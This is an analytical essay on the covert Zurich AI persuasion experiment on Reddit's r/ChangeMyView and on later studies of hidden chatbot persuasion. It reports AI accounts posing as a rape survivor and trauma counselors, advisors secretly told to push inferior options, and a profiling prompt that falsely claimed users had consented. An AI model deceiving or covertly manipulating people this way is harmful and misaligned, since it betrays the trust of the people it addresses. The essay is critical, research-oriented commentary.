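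Munger mocks the comparison, and he has a point. The scale distinguishes between general ability and skill at one narrow task, and chess programs have outperformed more than 99% of skilled players for decades without anyone calling that an existential risk. Writing comments that win deltas on one forum is also a narrow task. The serious arguments that highly persuasive AI would be dangerous depend on what such a system could get people to do, and a rank among Reddit commenters is weak evidence of that.

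The ranks are also less exact than they look, because the researchers compared the AI's average rate with the distribution of human rates as if they knew the AI's rate precisely. With about 159 posts, the true rate for Personalization could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 25%, and a rate at the lower end would rank lower. The difference between 98.2 and 96.5 among experts comes from the same 1.2-point gap in rates, so it isn't separate evidence in favor of personalization.

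### Totals that do not match

The figures in the abstract are not the only ones in circulation. The Decoder reports that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, a persuasive rate of

137 / 1,783 ≈ 7.7%.

This is lower than the rate in any of the three conditions, even Community Aligned. Combining the abstract's figures for the conditions gives a rate of about 14.6%, almost twice as high.

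| Source | Comments or posts | Deltas |
|---|---|---|
| *Can AI Change Your View?*, all posts answered | 1,061 posts | Not reported |
| *Can AI Change Your View?*, posts analyzed | 478 posts | About 70, calculated from the rates |
| The Decoder | 1,783 comments | 137 |
| Moderators, as Ho reports | About 1,700 comments | Not reported |
| Jaidka and Ahmed's archive | 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads | 6 to 12 per account |

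The total of 137 deltas is plausible. If the range of 6 to 12 per account refers to the 13 accounts that Reddit didn't shadow-ban, those accounts would have received between 78 and 156 altogether. The number of comments is harder to explain. If the system answered 1,061 posts and almost never commented twice in the same thread, it should have posted somewhat more than 1,061 comments, but the other sources give totals hundreds higher than that.

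Several things could explain part of the difference. The researchers wrote the abstract while the experiment was still running, so the later totals may include comments they had not yet counted. Some totals may include comments from accounts that Reddit shadow-banned, while others leave them out. Nobody could see these comments, so they could not have earned deltas. Jaidka and Ahmed's archive also covers five subreddits, but the researchers describe an experiment on only one, so some of the archived comments may not have been part of it. None of the published reports says which explanation is correct.

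The result depends heavily on which comments are counted. If every reported comment and delta is included, the AI's delta rate is 7.7%, which is almost three times the human baseline of 2.7% but less than half of the 18% reported in the news.

The researchers never published a full paper, which would normally settle such questions. After the experiment became public and drew widespread anger, a spokeswoman for the University of Zurich told Ho that they had decided not to publish the results. Only the extended abstract, their preregistered plan, and the archive of comments remain. The archive doesn't show which condition each comment belonged to, as Jaidka and Ahmed point out, so nobody outside the team can recalculate the rates or check whether personalization changed what the accounts wrote.

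## What the covert accounts wrote

After the experiment became public, Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release the archive of the AI accounts' comments. The archive doesn't show which experimental condition or model produced each comment. Jaidka and Ahmed analyzed all 1,532 comments and found that in about 43% of them, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a history of abuse. These claims were false, since language models wrote the comments. They matter for the debate about personalization because inventing a speaker to suit a thread is a way to tailor a message without any data about the reader.

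### The invented speakers

In February 2025, an account called flippitjiBBer replied to a post about sexual violence against men. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape who was 15 when a 22-year-old woman targeted him. The supposed survivor said he wasn't especially traumatized, agreed with the poster's overall premise, and argued that attention to male victims shouldn't come at women's expense.

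The moderators' notice, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, also lists an account that posed as a trauma counselor specializing in abuse. Live Science describes what may be the same persona, a domestic violence counselor who claimed that the most vulnerable women are those with overprotective parents. The claimed job makes a stranger's opinion about women look like the result of years of meeting victims.

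Other accounts invented families. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025) quotes a self-described "center-right centrist" who claimed to have a Hispanic wife whose relatives had never voted Republican but mostly wanted tight immigration control. The story isn't quite consistent, because the commenter first says that the wife's parents immigrated from El Salvador and then that her mother was born just inside the US border. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* mentions an account that opposed a ban on paid surrogacy and claimed to have been a surrogate mother.

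Moderators and journalists chose these examples, so they are probably more striking than the typical comment. Jaidka and Ahmed print some that are much more ordinary. In one, the speaker "works in tech" and has met construction workers who explain social issues better than most political analysts. In another, the speaker defends the seasoning of Costco's chicken without claiming any identity.

Willison quotes the instructions the researchers intended to give the models, which prohibited lying about "facts and real events" but added that "you are allowed to make up a persona" and describe past experiences. It is hard to see how a model could follow both parts, because readers treat a survivor's account as evidence of what abuse is like, so a made-up account is a lie about a fact.

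Jaidka and Ahmed appear to be mistaken in writing that at least some of the agents had instructions to disregard ethical implications in their persuasive exchanges. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the line about not worrying about ethical implications from the prompt for a different model, which guessed users' attributes from their posting history. The archive is therefore not good evidence of how models argue when told to ignore ethics.

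### How often the comments mentioned identity

Jaidka and Ahmed distinguish identity targeting, in which a comment refers to characteristics of the reader, from identity adoption, in which the speaker claims an identity in the first person. They used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to process each comment separately and mark the words that fit either definition.

| Use of identity | Comments | Share |
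|---|---|---|
| Targeting (the reader's identity) | 707 | 46.1% |
| Adoption (the speaker's identity) | 657 | 42.9% |
| At least one of the two | 1,030 | 67.2% |

The number of comments that did both follows from these totals:

707 + 657 − 1,030 = 334,

or about 22%. If the two were unrelated, about 303 comments would have done both by chance, so comments that referred to the reader's identity were only slightly more likely than others to claim one for the speaker.

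The figure for targeting probably overstates how often the accounts referred to the person they were answering. The list of things to mark included race, gender, religion, nationality, politics, age, trauma and occupation, and the model seems to have marked mentions of almost any social group. In one printed example, a comment about whether teenagers seek mental health diagnoses to be fashionable counts as targeting because it contains the word "teenagers". In another, the marked words are "Eastern religions" and "Abrahamic faiths". Neither example shows that the reader was a teenager or religious. The researchers found no systematic errors when they reviewed 50 comments with identity labels and 50 without, so they evidently accepted this broad reading. The method would also miss comments that used someone's attributes to choose a suitable argument but didn't mention them.

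The adoption figure is easier to interpret, because a first-person claim to be a lawyer or an immigrant is usually explicit. But it includes mild claims as well as serious ones, so it isn't the share of comments in which the accounts posed as victims or professionals.

### Tailoring the speaker to the thread

In the experiment, "Personalization" meant giving the models five attributes of the original poster. A model did not need these to invent a speaker, since it could infer from the text of a post about surrogacy that a former surrogate would be persuasive. Unlike ordinary commenters, who have to argue as themselves, the models could take on a new identity in each thread. The 33 accounts in the archive posted an average of 46 comments each, almost all in separate threads, so few readers would have seen one account claim two different identities.

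The Decoder suggests that the fabricated identities were part of the Personalization condition. They can't all have been. If the three conditions were about equal in size, roughly 511 of the 1,532 comments were personalized. Even if every one of those had claimed an identity, there would be

657 − 511 = 146

left over, about one in seven of the comments in the other two conditions. The real share is likely to be higher, since some personalized comments presumably claimed no identity. The calculation also assumes that nearly all of the archived comments belonged to the experiment and that the labels are roughly right.

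There is no obvious reason any condition would have been free of invented speakers. The comments used to train the Community Aligned model presumably included many true personal stories. A model that imitates such comments will also tell personal stories, but they will be made up.

The Generic replies were therefore generic only in that the models didn't have the five attributes. If a well-chosen invented speaker makes a reply more persuasive, it could have raised the persuasive rate in both the Generic and Personalization conditions, so the 1.2-point difference between them doesn't measure this effect. To measure it, the researchers would have had to forbid invented speakers in a random selection of threads. The two kinds of tailoring could also work together. For example, a model told that a poster is conservative could claim to be center-right, but the archive can't show whether this happened.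 Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that concern about personalization should extend from who receives a message to "who appears to be speaking".

Willison points out that, because of these inventions, the AI's lead over people may only show that debaters, human or machine, who can make up personal stories beat those who stick to the truth. Some of the forum's human users surely lie too, though without having been given permission.

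The stories may also have helped the accounts avoid detection. *I understand your perspective* cites earlier research in which people took first-person pronouns and family topics as signs of a human author. The comment about the Hispanic wife has plenty of both.

### Disagreement and appeals to authority

To study the style of argument in the comments, Jaidka and Ahmed adapted a scheme that Bender, Morgan and colleagues used in *Annotating Social Acts* (2011) to label 365 discussions among Wikipedia editors. The scheme covers "alignment moves", which show agreement or disagreement with someone, and "authority claims", which give readers a reason to trust the writer. Llama marked every instance it found, so one comment could have several labels.

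| Label | What counted | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Negative alignment | Disagreeing, correcting, reframing a premise | 93.3% |
| Positive alignment | Conceding a point, agreeing in part, acknowledging a concern | 72.6% |
| Outside sources | Laws, studies, reports | 74.8% |
| Personal experience | First-person claims based on direct experience | 64.7% |
| Social expectations | What most people supposedly believe | 15.5% |
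| Institutional position | A role in an organization | 6.5% |
| Credentials | Education, training or professional expertise | 3.9% |
| Forum rules | The norms of the platform | 0.1% |

The forum requires direct replies to challenge the poster, which would by itself produce a disagreement rate near 100%, so the high rate doesn't show that the accounts were unusually combative. The rate of agreement is more informative. The two rates add up to 165.9%, so at least 65.9% of the comments must have both agreed and disagreed with something. Conceding a point before attacking the rest is a standard debating technique, and most of the accounts' comments probably did something like it.

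The label for outside sources means only that a comment appealed to one. For example, it applies to a comment that a proposal to end voting rights at 50 is unconstitutional, because the comment invokes the law. Llama's instructions did not include checking whether a source existed or supported the argument. Fact-heavy replies were less accurate in the Levers experiments, so a high rate of references does not guarantee good evidence.

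The accounts usually claimed personal experience and rarely claimed credentials. They cited experience in 991 comments and adopted an identity in only 657, so at least a fifth of all comments described an experience without saying who the speaker was. A language model has no such experiences, so the 42.9% figure understates the share of comments that contained false first-person claims.

The figure for experience also has the weakest validation. Jaidka and Ahmed don't report a new check of the authority labels and rely on an earlier one in Churina and Jaidka's *Incivility and Rigidity* (2024). But that paper's instructions to annotators listed only forum rules, outside sources and social expectations as types of authority. Agreement on those three is little evidence that a model can reliably recognize a claim of personal experience.

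### The comparison with human comments

Jaidka and Ahmed say the accounts "inverted" the human pattern on every dimension. According to their summary of earlier work on the forum, most human counterarguments contain no authority claim, the ones that contain one rely more on experience than on outside sources, and agreement and disagreement are about equally common.

This comparison is shaky because the earlier studies used different measures. Verma, Jaidka and Churina (2024), in *Auditing Counterfire*, searched for exact phrases that Wikipedia editors had used to express agreement or claim authority. That search would miss a Reddit user who writes "my sister went through this", while a language model reading the whole comment would probably catch it. Churina and Jaidka had annotators score agreement and disagreement from 0 to 12 in arguments generated by GPT-3.5, which differs from counting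 comments that contain any disagreement. Some of the gap between the covert accounts and people could come from these differences in method.

Length and topic could also explain part of the difference. The accounts' comments were usually long enough to include both a study and an anecdote, while many human comments were not. Both earlier studies focused on political discussions, while the accounts argued about nearly any topic. A fair test would apply the same labels to human comments from the same threads, which Jaidka and Ahmed call a priority for future work.

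### Faulty reasoning

Jaidka and Ahmed also looked for eight mental shortcuts that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described. In their table, the most common is the availability heuristic, which means judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They told Llama to mark it when a comment used a vivid case as evidence of how often something happens, and it appears in 43.8% of comments. The representativeness heuristic, judging likelihood by resemblance to a typical case, is second at 40.5%. Attribute substitution, replacing a hard question with an easier one, is third at 40.4%. Confirmation bias is fifth at 24.4%, although the paper's abstract and discussion name it first among the most common.

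The discussion may describe an earlier version of the labels. The researchers tightened their definitions after a first round, and the final version counts one-sided advocacy as confirmation bias only if the writer suppresses or dismisses contrary evidence. Under a looser definition, confirmation bias could easily have ranked first, since nearly every persuasive comment is one-sided. The paper doesn't explain why the discussion and the table differ, but the table is more reliable.

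These labels received the most careful checking. Two people reviewed 400 of them, and the model agreed with one reviewer in 94.7% of cases and with the other in 96.0%. The researchers had used the same 400 cases to improve the definitions, so they describe these figures as an upper limit on accuracy for new comments. The labels identify flaws in the arguments but don't measure how the arguments affected readers' thinking. People on the forum presumably reason from vivid anecdotes too, but there is no human figure to compare with the 43.8%.

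### Which comments earned deltas

Nobody has shown that any of these features made the comments persuasive. Jaidka and Ahmed analyzed only the text and did not compare comments that earned deltas with those that didn't. Such a comparison would be useful but hard to interpret, because a link between personal stories and deltas could reflect the topic. A thread about abuse attracts more personal stories than one about tax policy, and its poster may also be more or less willing to award a delta.

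The labels may also leave out another important kind of tailoring that needs only the post itself, which is matching its tone. The planned instructions were for the models to adapt their strategy to the tone of the other person's opinion. *I understand your perspective* analyzed human discussions and found that replies matching the social tone of the original post, for example by meeting conflict with conflict, were more likely to change the poster's mind.

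## How the Zurich experiment was exposed and judged

The researchers revealed the experiment themselves in March 2025, after they had finished collecting data, in a private message to the moderators of r/ChangeMyView. The moderators told the forum's users on 26 April. By 29 April, Reddit had threatened legal action, the University of Zurich had confirmed that it had formally warned the principal investigator, and the team had dropped its plan to publish. The case left open the question of who could give permission for a realistic test of covert persuasion.

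### From ethics review to public notice

In April 2024, the Ethics Committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in political debate. Of the project's four studies, only the Reddit study used AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, a university spokeswoman said in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The advice was not legally binding.

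The researchers could not have followed the committee's advice about the forum's rules and still run the study they planned, because the forum bans undisclosed AI comments. They would have had to label the comments or persuade the moderators to make an exception, which the moderators say they would have refused. If the advice had been binding, it would probably have stopped the experiment.

The accounts started posting in November 2024. According to the moderators' notice, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the ethics committee had authorized "values based arguments", but the researchers switched to personalized and fine-tuned ones during the experiment without first consulting the committee. If that is right, the committee never assessed the profiling of users, the part of the study that raises the most serious privacy questions.

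In their message to the moderators in March 2025, the researchers apologized for breaking the rule against AI comments but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it. They included a draft of their results and a list of their accounts. The moderators waited to tell the forum, to give the university time to answer an ethics complaint. They asked the university to advise against publication, review how the study was approved, apologize publicly, and require researchers to get moderators' permission before experimenting on users. The researchers had also mentioned a rule that let applicants submit a group of studies before working out the details of each one, and the moderators objected to it.

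The chair of the ethics committee replied that a careful investigation had taken place and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The committee had no legal power to stop publication. The university argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the project produced "important insights" and the risks were "minimal". The moderators rejected this and published their notice on Saturday 26 April.

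On the Monday, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said Reddit had banned the accounts and was preparing "formal legal demands" to the university and the researchers. On 29 April, the university told Retraction Watch that it would investigate in detail and that the researchers had decided not to publish. The team later offered a "full and deeply felt apology" and said it had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) mentioned the apology on 28 May.

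### Investigations without a public result

As of early December 2026, no outcome appears to be public for the university's investigation, Reddit's legal demands, or the privacy questions that Dominika Blonski, the Zurich cantonal data protection commissioner, was considering in 2025. Lee never specified what Reddit's demands were.

Blonski told Swissinfo that media reports pointed to possible violations of data protection law, especially in the profiling of Reddit users, but she had not opened a formal investigation. Her office first had to find out whether the university or individual researchers were responsible, because Swiss cantonal commissioners supervise public bodies such as universities, while a federal commissioner deals with private individuals and companies.

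The university's statements make it harder to establish who was responsible. It told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that none of its researchers or students were working on the project while it ran. Yet it had formally warned the principal investigator and defended the project's value to the moderators, and the researchers had cited a University of Zurich approval number in their message. These facts could be consistent if, for example, the university warned someone other than the researcher who left. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because the university has kept the names secret for privacy reasons.

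The known consequences for the team are the warning, the banned accounts and the loss of a publication. The Swiss press review Synopsis reports that the university has promised to coordinate with online communities before future experiments and to make "firmer recommendations". Researchers can still ignore these recommendations.

Reddit faced some criticism too. A spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment, which is consistent with its having shadow-banned 21 of the 34 early on. Alpert and Adams ask why it waited for the moderators to complain before banning accounts. Lee may well be right that Reddit didn't know about the study, since it could have detected suspicious accounts without discovering that they were part of a university experiment. Still, 13 accounts kept posting for four months. Reddit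 says it has since improved its detection tools.

### The case against the experiment

The basic objection is that people became research subjects without agreeing to it. The bioethicist Angeliki Kerasidou told Ho that deception can be acceptable in research with high social value, but that informed consent underpins respect for people and their autonomy. The researchers had described their experiment as "an ethical scenario" because users of r/ChangeMyView ask for arguments against their own views. That makes it less objectionable than covertly persuading people who never invited a debate. But the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI, so users had not agreed to hear arguments from it.

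The researchers also deceived users in two ways. They hid that an AI was writing the comments, and they let it pose as people such as a rape survivor and a trauma counselor. Only the first deception was necessary for a covert test of AI persuasion. The researchers could have told the models to argue without claiming any personal history, which would also have kept the false identities from affecting the results.

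One of the moderators said in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* that the invented speakers also broke Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation of "an individual or an entity". That is debatable, since the rule could refer only to posing as a particular real person, and these people didn't exist. The forum's ban on undisclosed AI is much clearer, and the researchers admitted breaking it.

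The researchers also made a false statement to a language model as part of the profiling. According to 404 Media, the prompt for guessing users' attributes included the claim that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", but they had done neither. The researchers probably added this claim because they knew the model might refuse to profile people without permission. The posts were public, but combining details from them, such as a city mentioned in one thread and an age in another, can reveal things that users never chose to disclose together.

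Finally, the experiment may have harmed people who never received an AI reply. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether users would still trust that they were arguing with people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. The evidence for this harm is mainly what users wrote afterwards, including in some of the roughly 1,500 comments on the moderators' notice. It doesn't show whether people left or became less willing to change their minds. It is easier to show that the experiment created extra work for the unpaid moderators, who had to deal with the disclosure, the complaint and the angry users.

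### How well the defences hold up

The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful. This is better than letting the system post by itself, but it means that a person approved the comments in which an AI posed as a rape victim. The moderators' examples also include a comment accusing members of a religious group of causing hundreds of deaths. The reviewers either missed these problems or didn't consider them harmful. A reviewer also can't tell from the text whether a made-up story of abuse will distress a reader, because that depends on the reader's history.

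The claim that the ethics committee had approved the study is weak as well. The committee advised the researchers to inform participants "as much as possible", which arguably left room for their reply that prior consent was impractical. But it also advised them to follow the platform's rules fully, without any similar qualification. Even a valid approval would not have covered a later switch to personalized arguments that the committee had not seen.

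The university and the researchers also argued that the experiment did little harm. The researchers called the volume of comments negligible because their accounts posted 10 to 15 a day, about 0.2% of the forum's daily average of 7,000. But that share doesn't measure the risk to an individual. The system answered 1,061 posts, and each reply was an attempt to change the mind of the person who wrote the post, however many other comments appeared that day.

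In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, an August 2025 interview in Horizons, the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst defined a low-risk study as one whose only risks are the kinds people face in daily life. She thought the fake trauma therapist would probably have disqualified the experiment as low-risk, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. A defender could reply that people do so on Reddit all the time, and that some of those stories are surely false. But the researchers can't show that the risk was minimal for everyone involved, because they didn't ask the people they deceived how the experiment had affected them.

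Their argument that the topic is important is stronger. The moderators went too far when they wrote that the research "demonstrates nothing new", because nobody could be sure that earlier results from paid volunteers applied to people arguing on a real forum. However, an experiment's value also depends on whether it can answer its question. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics". The forum's users took part in a study that was far too small to answer one of its main questions, whether personal data helped. Its comparison with human commenters was also unfair in several ways.

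The argument over publication is more evenly balanced. Withholding the results doesn't undo the deception. The moderators wanted to discourage researchers from running similar experiments, which makes sense for academics, whose careers depend on publications, but won't deter propagandists. The draft spread anyway, and its claims were harder to check without a full paper.

The researchers' most serious defence is that telling people would have spoiled the test. They argued that studies with consent can't show how people behave when they are "unaware of persuasive attempts", as they would be if someone were trying to manipulate them. They are right that people who know they are in a persuasion experiment may become more suspicious or more cooperative. But this only justifies hiding the purpose from the people being tested, and doesn't explain why the researchers couldn't have asked the moderators,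 who could have kept the secret.

There are also partial solutions. The psychologists Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, whose work Swissinfo cites, describe misinformation studies that give recruits a vaguer account of the research, such as that it concerns news consumption, and explain the real purpose afterwards. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, participants agreed to take part without knowing whether their opponent was a person or an AI. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, went further by giving some participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their views over eight weeks. None of these designs recreates a forum where people don't know that researchers are involved, but they make it difficult to argue that covertly entering someone else's community was the only way to learn about hidden persuasion.

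### Whether a community can consent

Hurst accepts that researchers may sometimes skip individual consent, but only if the study is low-risk, no other scientific method can answer the question, and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify it. They must also tell participants as soon as possible afterwards, explain why, and let them withdraw their data. The Zurich researchers wrote to the moderators, but no published account mentions individual messages to the original posters or an offer to withdraw. The researchers abandoned the whole dataset only after a public scandal, which had much the same effect on the data as if everyone had withdrawn.

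Hurst considers the moderators' permission a separate requirement. Ethicists first applied this rule to research in rural communities, and it also applies to schools, where a researcher asks the administration before approaching any pupils. In both cases somebody has taken on the job of protecting a shared space, and Hurst thinks the researchers should have recognized that the moderators had the same role. She says that on an ethics committee she would have required the moderators' authorization and a debrief, but admits that she might not have foreseen the fake abuse victims.

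Her argument explains a harm that individual consent can't prevent. Even if every original poster had privately agreed to receive AI replies, other users would still have read and answered them believing that a person had written them, and would have had the same reason to distrust the forum once they found out. Jaidka and Ahmed similarly suggest that future guidelines may need to require consultation with communities and prohibit identity impersonation in places where people deliberate.

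Moderators have limited authority to speak for 3.8 million people. They can't agree on behalf of an abuse survivor that strangers may lie to them about abuse. If moderators did approve a secret experiment, users might also feel betrayed by the people meant to protect them. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested that the forum could ask its users whether they would accept occasional covert research, without saying when it would happen. The suggestion was based on the ethicist Sissela Bok's idea that people can consent to a type of secret without knowing the details. The commenter expected most users to say no, but argued that this was no excuse for not asking them.

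A permission rule could also protect platforms and moderators who don't deserve it. In 2014, Facebook drew criticism for secretly altering users' news feeds to study their moods. If outsiders needed a company's approval for every experiment on its platform, the company could study its users while blocking research that might embarrass it. That would be a good reason to make exceptions for researchers investigating a platform or its moderators. It gives the Zurich team less of an excuse, because they were using r/ChangeMyView to test their own bots, not investigating it for wrongdoing.

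Several critics of the experiment still want more independent research. One is the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network that defends the right to study technology's effects on society. *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments* quotes its judgment that the experiment was unquestionably unethical and failed the users, the groups the AI impersonated, the forum and other scientists. Other scientists have reason to worry because a platform that has been through a scandal may restrict honest researchers too. Logan MacGregor, the moderator who told Ho that he felt violated, also thought the researchers were "well-meaning" and right about the challenge AI poses. The moderators say they are happy to give researchers data and help, especially when they ask first. They don't mind researchers observing users, but they object to manipulation.

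### OpenAI's test on archived threads

The moderators cited OpenAI's research as a more ethical design. The company used a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView discussions and posted nothing on the forum. OpenAI (2024) included this research in the system card for its o1 models, the document that reports their safety evaluations.

A model receives a user's original post and writes a reply meant to change that user's mind. Human evaluators then rate how persuasive they find the AI replies and human replies from the forum. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one, so 50% would mean AI and human replies did equally well.

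Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users* reports that GPT-3.5, from 2022, scored 38%, o1-mini 77% and the full o1 model in the high 80s. o3-mini scored the headline 82% in early 2025. None of these models reached 95%, OpenAI's threshold for "clear superhuman performance".

These scores can't be compared directly with the percentile ranks in the Zurich abstract, which ranked the AI against individual users. OpenAI compared single replies, so despite the headline, a score of 82% doesn't mean that a model is more persuasive than 82% of users. The human replies were selected at random, so they presumably included careless ones. A model could also win by scoring 2 when the human reply scored 1, even if neither would have convinced anyone.

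The evaluators did not write the original posts, so the test can't show whether a reply would have changed the poster's mind. It is particularly unsuited to studying personalization. If OpenAI gave a model the poster's age and politics, the model would tailor its reply to the poster, but an evaluator would rate it and could find it mismatched even if it suited the poster perfectly. To test personalization, OpenAI would need evaluators who held the view in question and supplied their own attributes, as participants did in the large conversation experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

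OpenAI's test, whose design the moderators preferred, also used archived posts without asking the users who wrote them, although OpenAI has an agreement with Reddit to train models on its content. Not asking for consent is common in research on public posts. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9% of studies mentioned an ethics board or something similar. OpenAI's test avoids deceiving people or disrupting their discussions, which seems to be what the moderators care about most, but it leaves open whether users should have a say in how companies use what they wrote.

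When the moderators praised this design, OpenAI had already decided to stop testing models for persuasion risk before release. A new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for severe risks from advanced AI, took effect on 15 April, eleven days before the moderators' notice, and it no longer tracks persuasion. OpenAI explained that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, quotes this reason and finds it unconvincing. The commentary points out that the earlier framework had a threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief.

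OpenAI therefore appears to have retired the archived-thread test as a routine check, though it may still use something similar internally. Fortune (2025) reports that the company planned to rely on terms of service that restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring how people use its models after release. Monitoring could catch real campaigns that a laboratory test would never reveal, but only after they have started. It also doesn't give outsiders a score for comparing one model with the next.

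## Later experiments on hidden persuasion by chatbots

The Zurich accounts openly tried to persuade people but hid that an AI was writing. People who use a chatbot for recipes and work emails know it is an AI, but it could have a political aim they don't expect. Kalla tested this kind of hidden persuasion in a field experiment published in November 2026, and eight weeks of it barely changed people's views.

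### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had an agenda

Kalla built a chatbot for the study and randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. In the stealth group, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The comparison group used the chatbot without this modification. The third group did too, but then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

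| Group | Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation shifted participants' views about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion. This also shows that the participants were not unusually stubborn and that the policy was not unusually hard to argue about. On a 100-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations would be about 9 to 11 points, close to the average of 9.4 in the Levers experiments.

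The stealth effect may well be zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,053 people, and the standard error of a difference between two groups would be

√(2 / 1,053) ≈ 0.044

standard deviations. The 95% interval would then run from about −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for people's initial views would narrow it, but even the upper end of the wider interval is only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

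The participants used the study's chatbot, so they presumably knew they were taking part in some kind of research, even though the stealth group didn't know what the chatbot was trying to do. The Zurich researchers' subjects didn't know they were in a study. Kalla's approach is easier to defend, but it may have made the test less realistic. People might discuss politics less freely with a researcher's chatbot than with the assistant they normally use, which would give the chatbot fewer chances to persuade them.

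### Weak persuasion or few chances

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), separates two steps in persuasion: people have to receive a message, and then they have to accept it. A small average effect can come from a failure at either step. Roughly,

average effect = share of people who receive the argument × effect on those people.

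Suppose that a hidden argument works exactly as well as an open conversation. The stealth result would then mean that the argument reached

0.034 / 0.36 ≈ 9%

of the group. Alternatively, it may have reached everyone and been about a tenth as effective. The averages fit both explanations equally well, and the difference matters a great deal. If the arguments were weak, people are fairly safe from this kind of manipulation. If the topic rarely came up, they are safe only while they don't discuss politics with a chatbot.

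Another experiment suggests that hidden persuasion can be powerful when the conversation is about the decision the AI is meant to influence. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants asked an AI advisor about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some of the advisors had secret instructions to promote an inferior option. These advisors raised the odds that people would prefer that option roughly five- to eightfold, yet most people still called them helpful. The shift was as large as 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones.

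This makes it harder to argue that secrecy itself weakens persuasion. But few people have a settled opinion about which of four fitness trackers is best, and these participants had come to the advisor for a recommendation, whereas an opinion on economic policy may rest on years of party loyalty. The advice experiment therefore lends some support to the idea that Kalla's chatbot had too few chances, but it doesn't show that more chances would have produced a shift close to 38 points.

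Stealth also limits how much a chatbot can say. The most persuasive models in the Levers experiments made dozens of factual claims about one policy. If a chatbot did this while helping someone with a budget, the user would quickly notice. A sentence or two of slanted context is easier to hide, but contains far fewer of the factual claims that seem to persuade people. The open conversation also came after the period of ordinary use, so any effect the stealth chatbot had in the first weeks had more time to fade than the effect of the open conversation.

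A researcher could separate these explanations by assigning everyone to discuss the policy with a chatbot and varying only whether the chatbot's aim was hidden. Comparing stealth users who brought up the policy with those who didn't would be less informative, because people who talk to a chatbot about economics probably differ from people who don't.

### What this means for the Zurich result

Kalla's experiment does not contradict the persuasion rates of 17% to 18% that the Zurich researchers reported for their generic and personalized replies. Original posters on r/ChangeMyView had asked for counterarguments, so it was not very hard to reach them with an argument or get them to consider it, but both may have been hard in Kalla's experiment.

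The Zurich rates therefore describe what can happen after someone asks for an argument. They are a poor guide to how well a hidden persuader would do with people who want help with a spreadsheet, or with the much larger number of Reddit users who never post on a debating forum. The Zurich experiment also measured deltas, while the other measured attitudes towards a policy.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. That seems right for a chatbot that waits for its topic to come up. But a chatbot could also raise the topic itself or slant its answers to related questions. The experiment tested neither approach and covered only one policy. If the estimated shift of one percentage point is real, it would still matter in a close referendum where most voters used the same chatbot.

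### A chatbot that reads heart rate and pupils

*Sensed but Not Told* tested personalization based on signals from a person's body. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors and each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen from a list. In two of the conversations, the software sent the model measures of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. The model was instructed to infer the person's state from these signals and adapt its tone without mentioning them.

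The participants had agreed to take part in a study, but the researchers told them about the sensing only after the second conversation.

| Outcome, on a seven-point scale | Difference when the model had the signals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rated persuasiveness, before people knew | +1.42 | 0.66 to 2.17 |
| Rated persuasiveness, after people knew | +0.33 | −0.11 to 0.78 |
| Shift in opinion towards the chatbot, all conversations | +0.57 | 0.06 to 1.07 |

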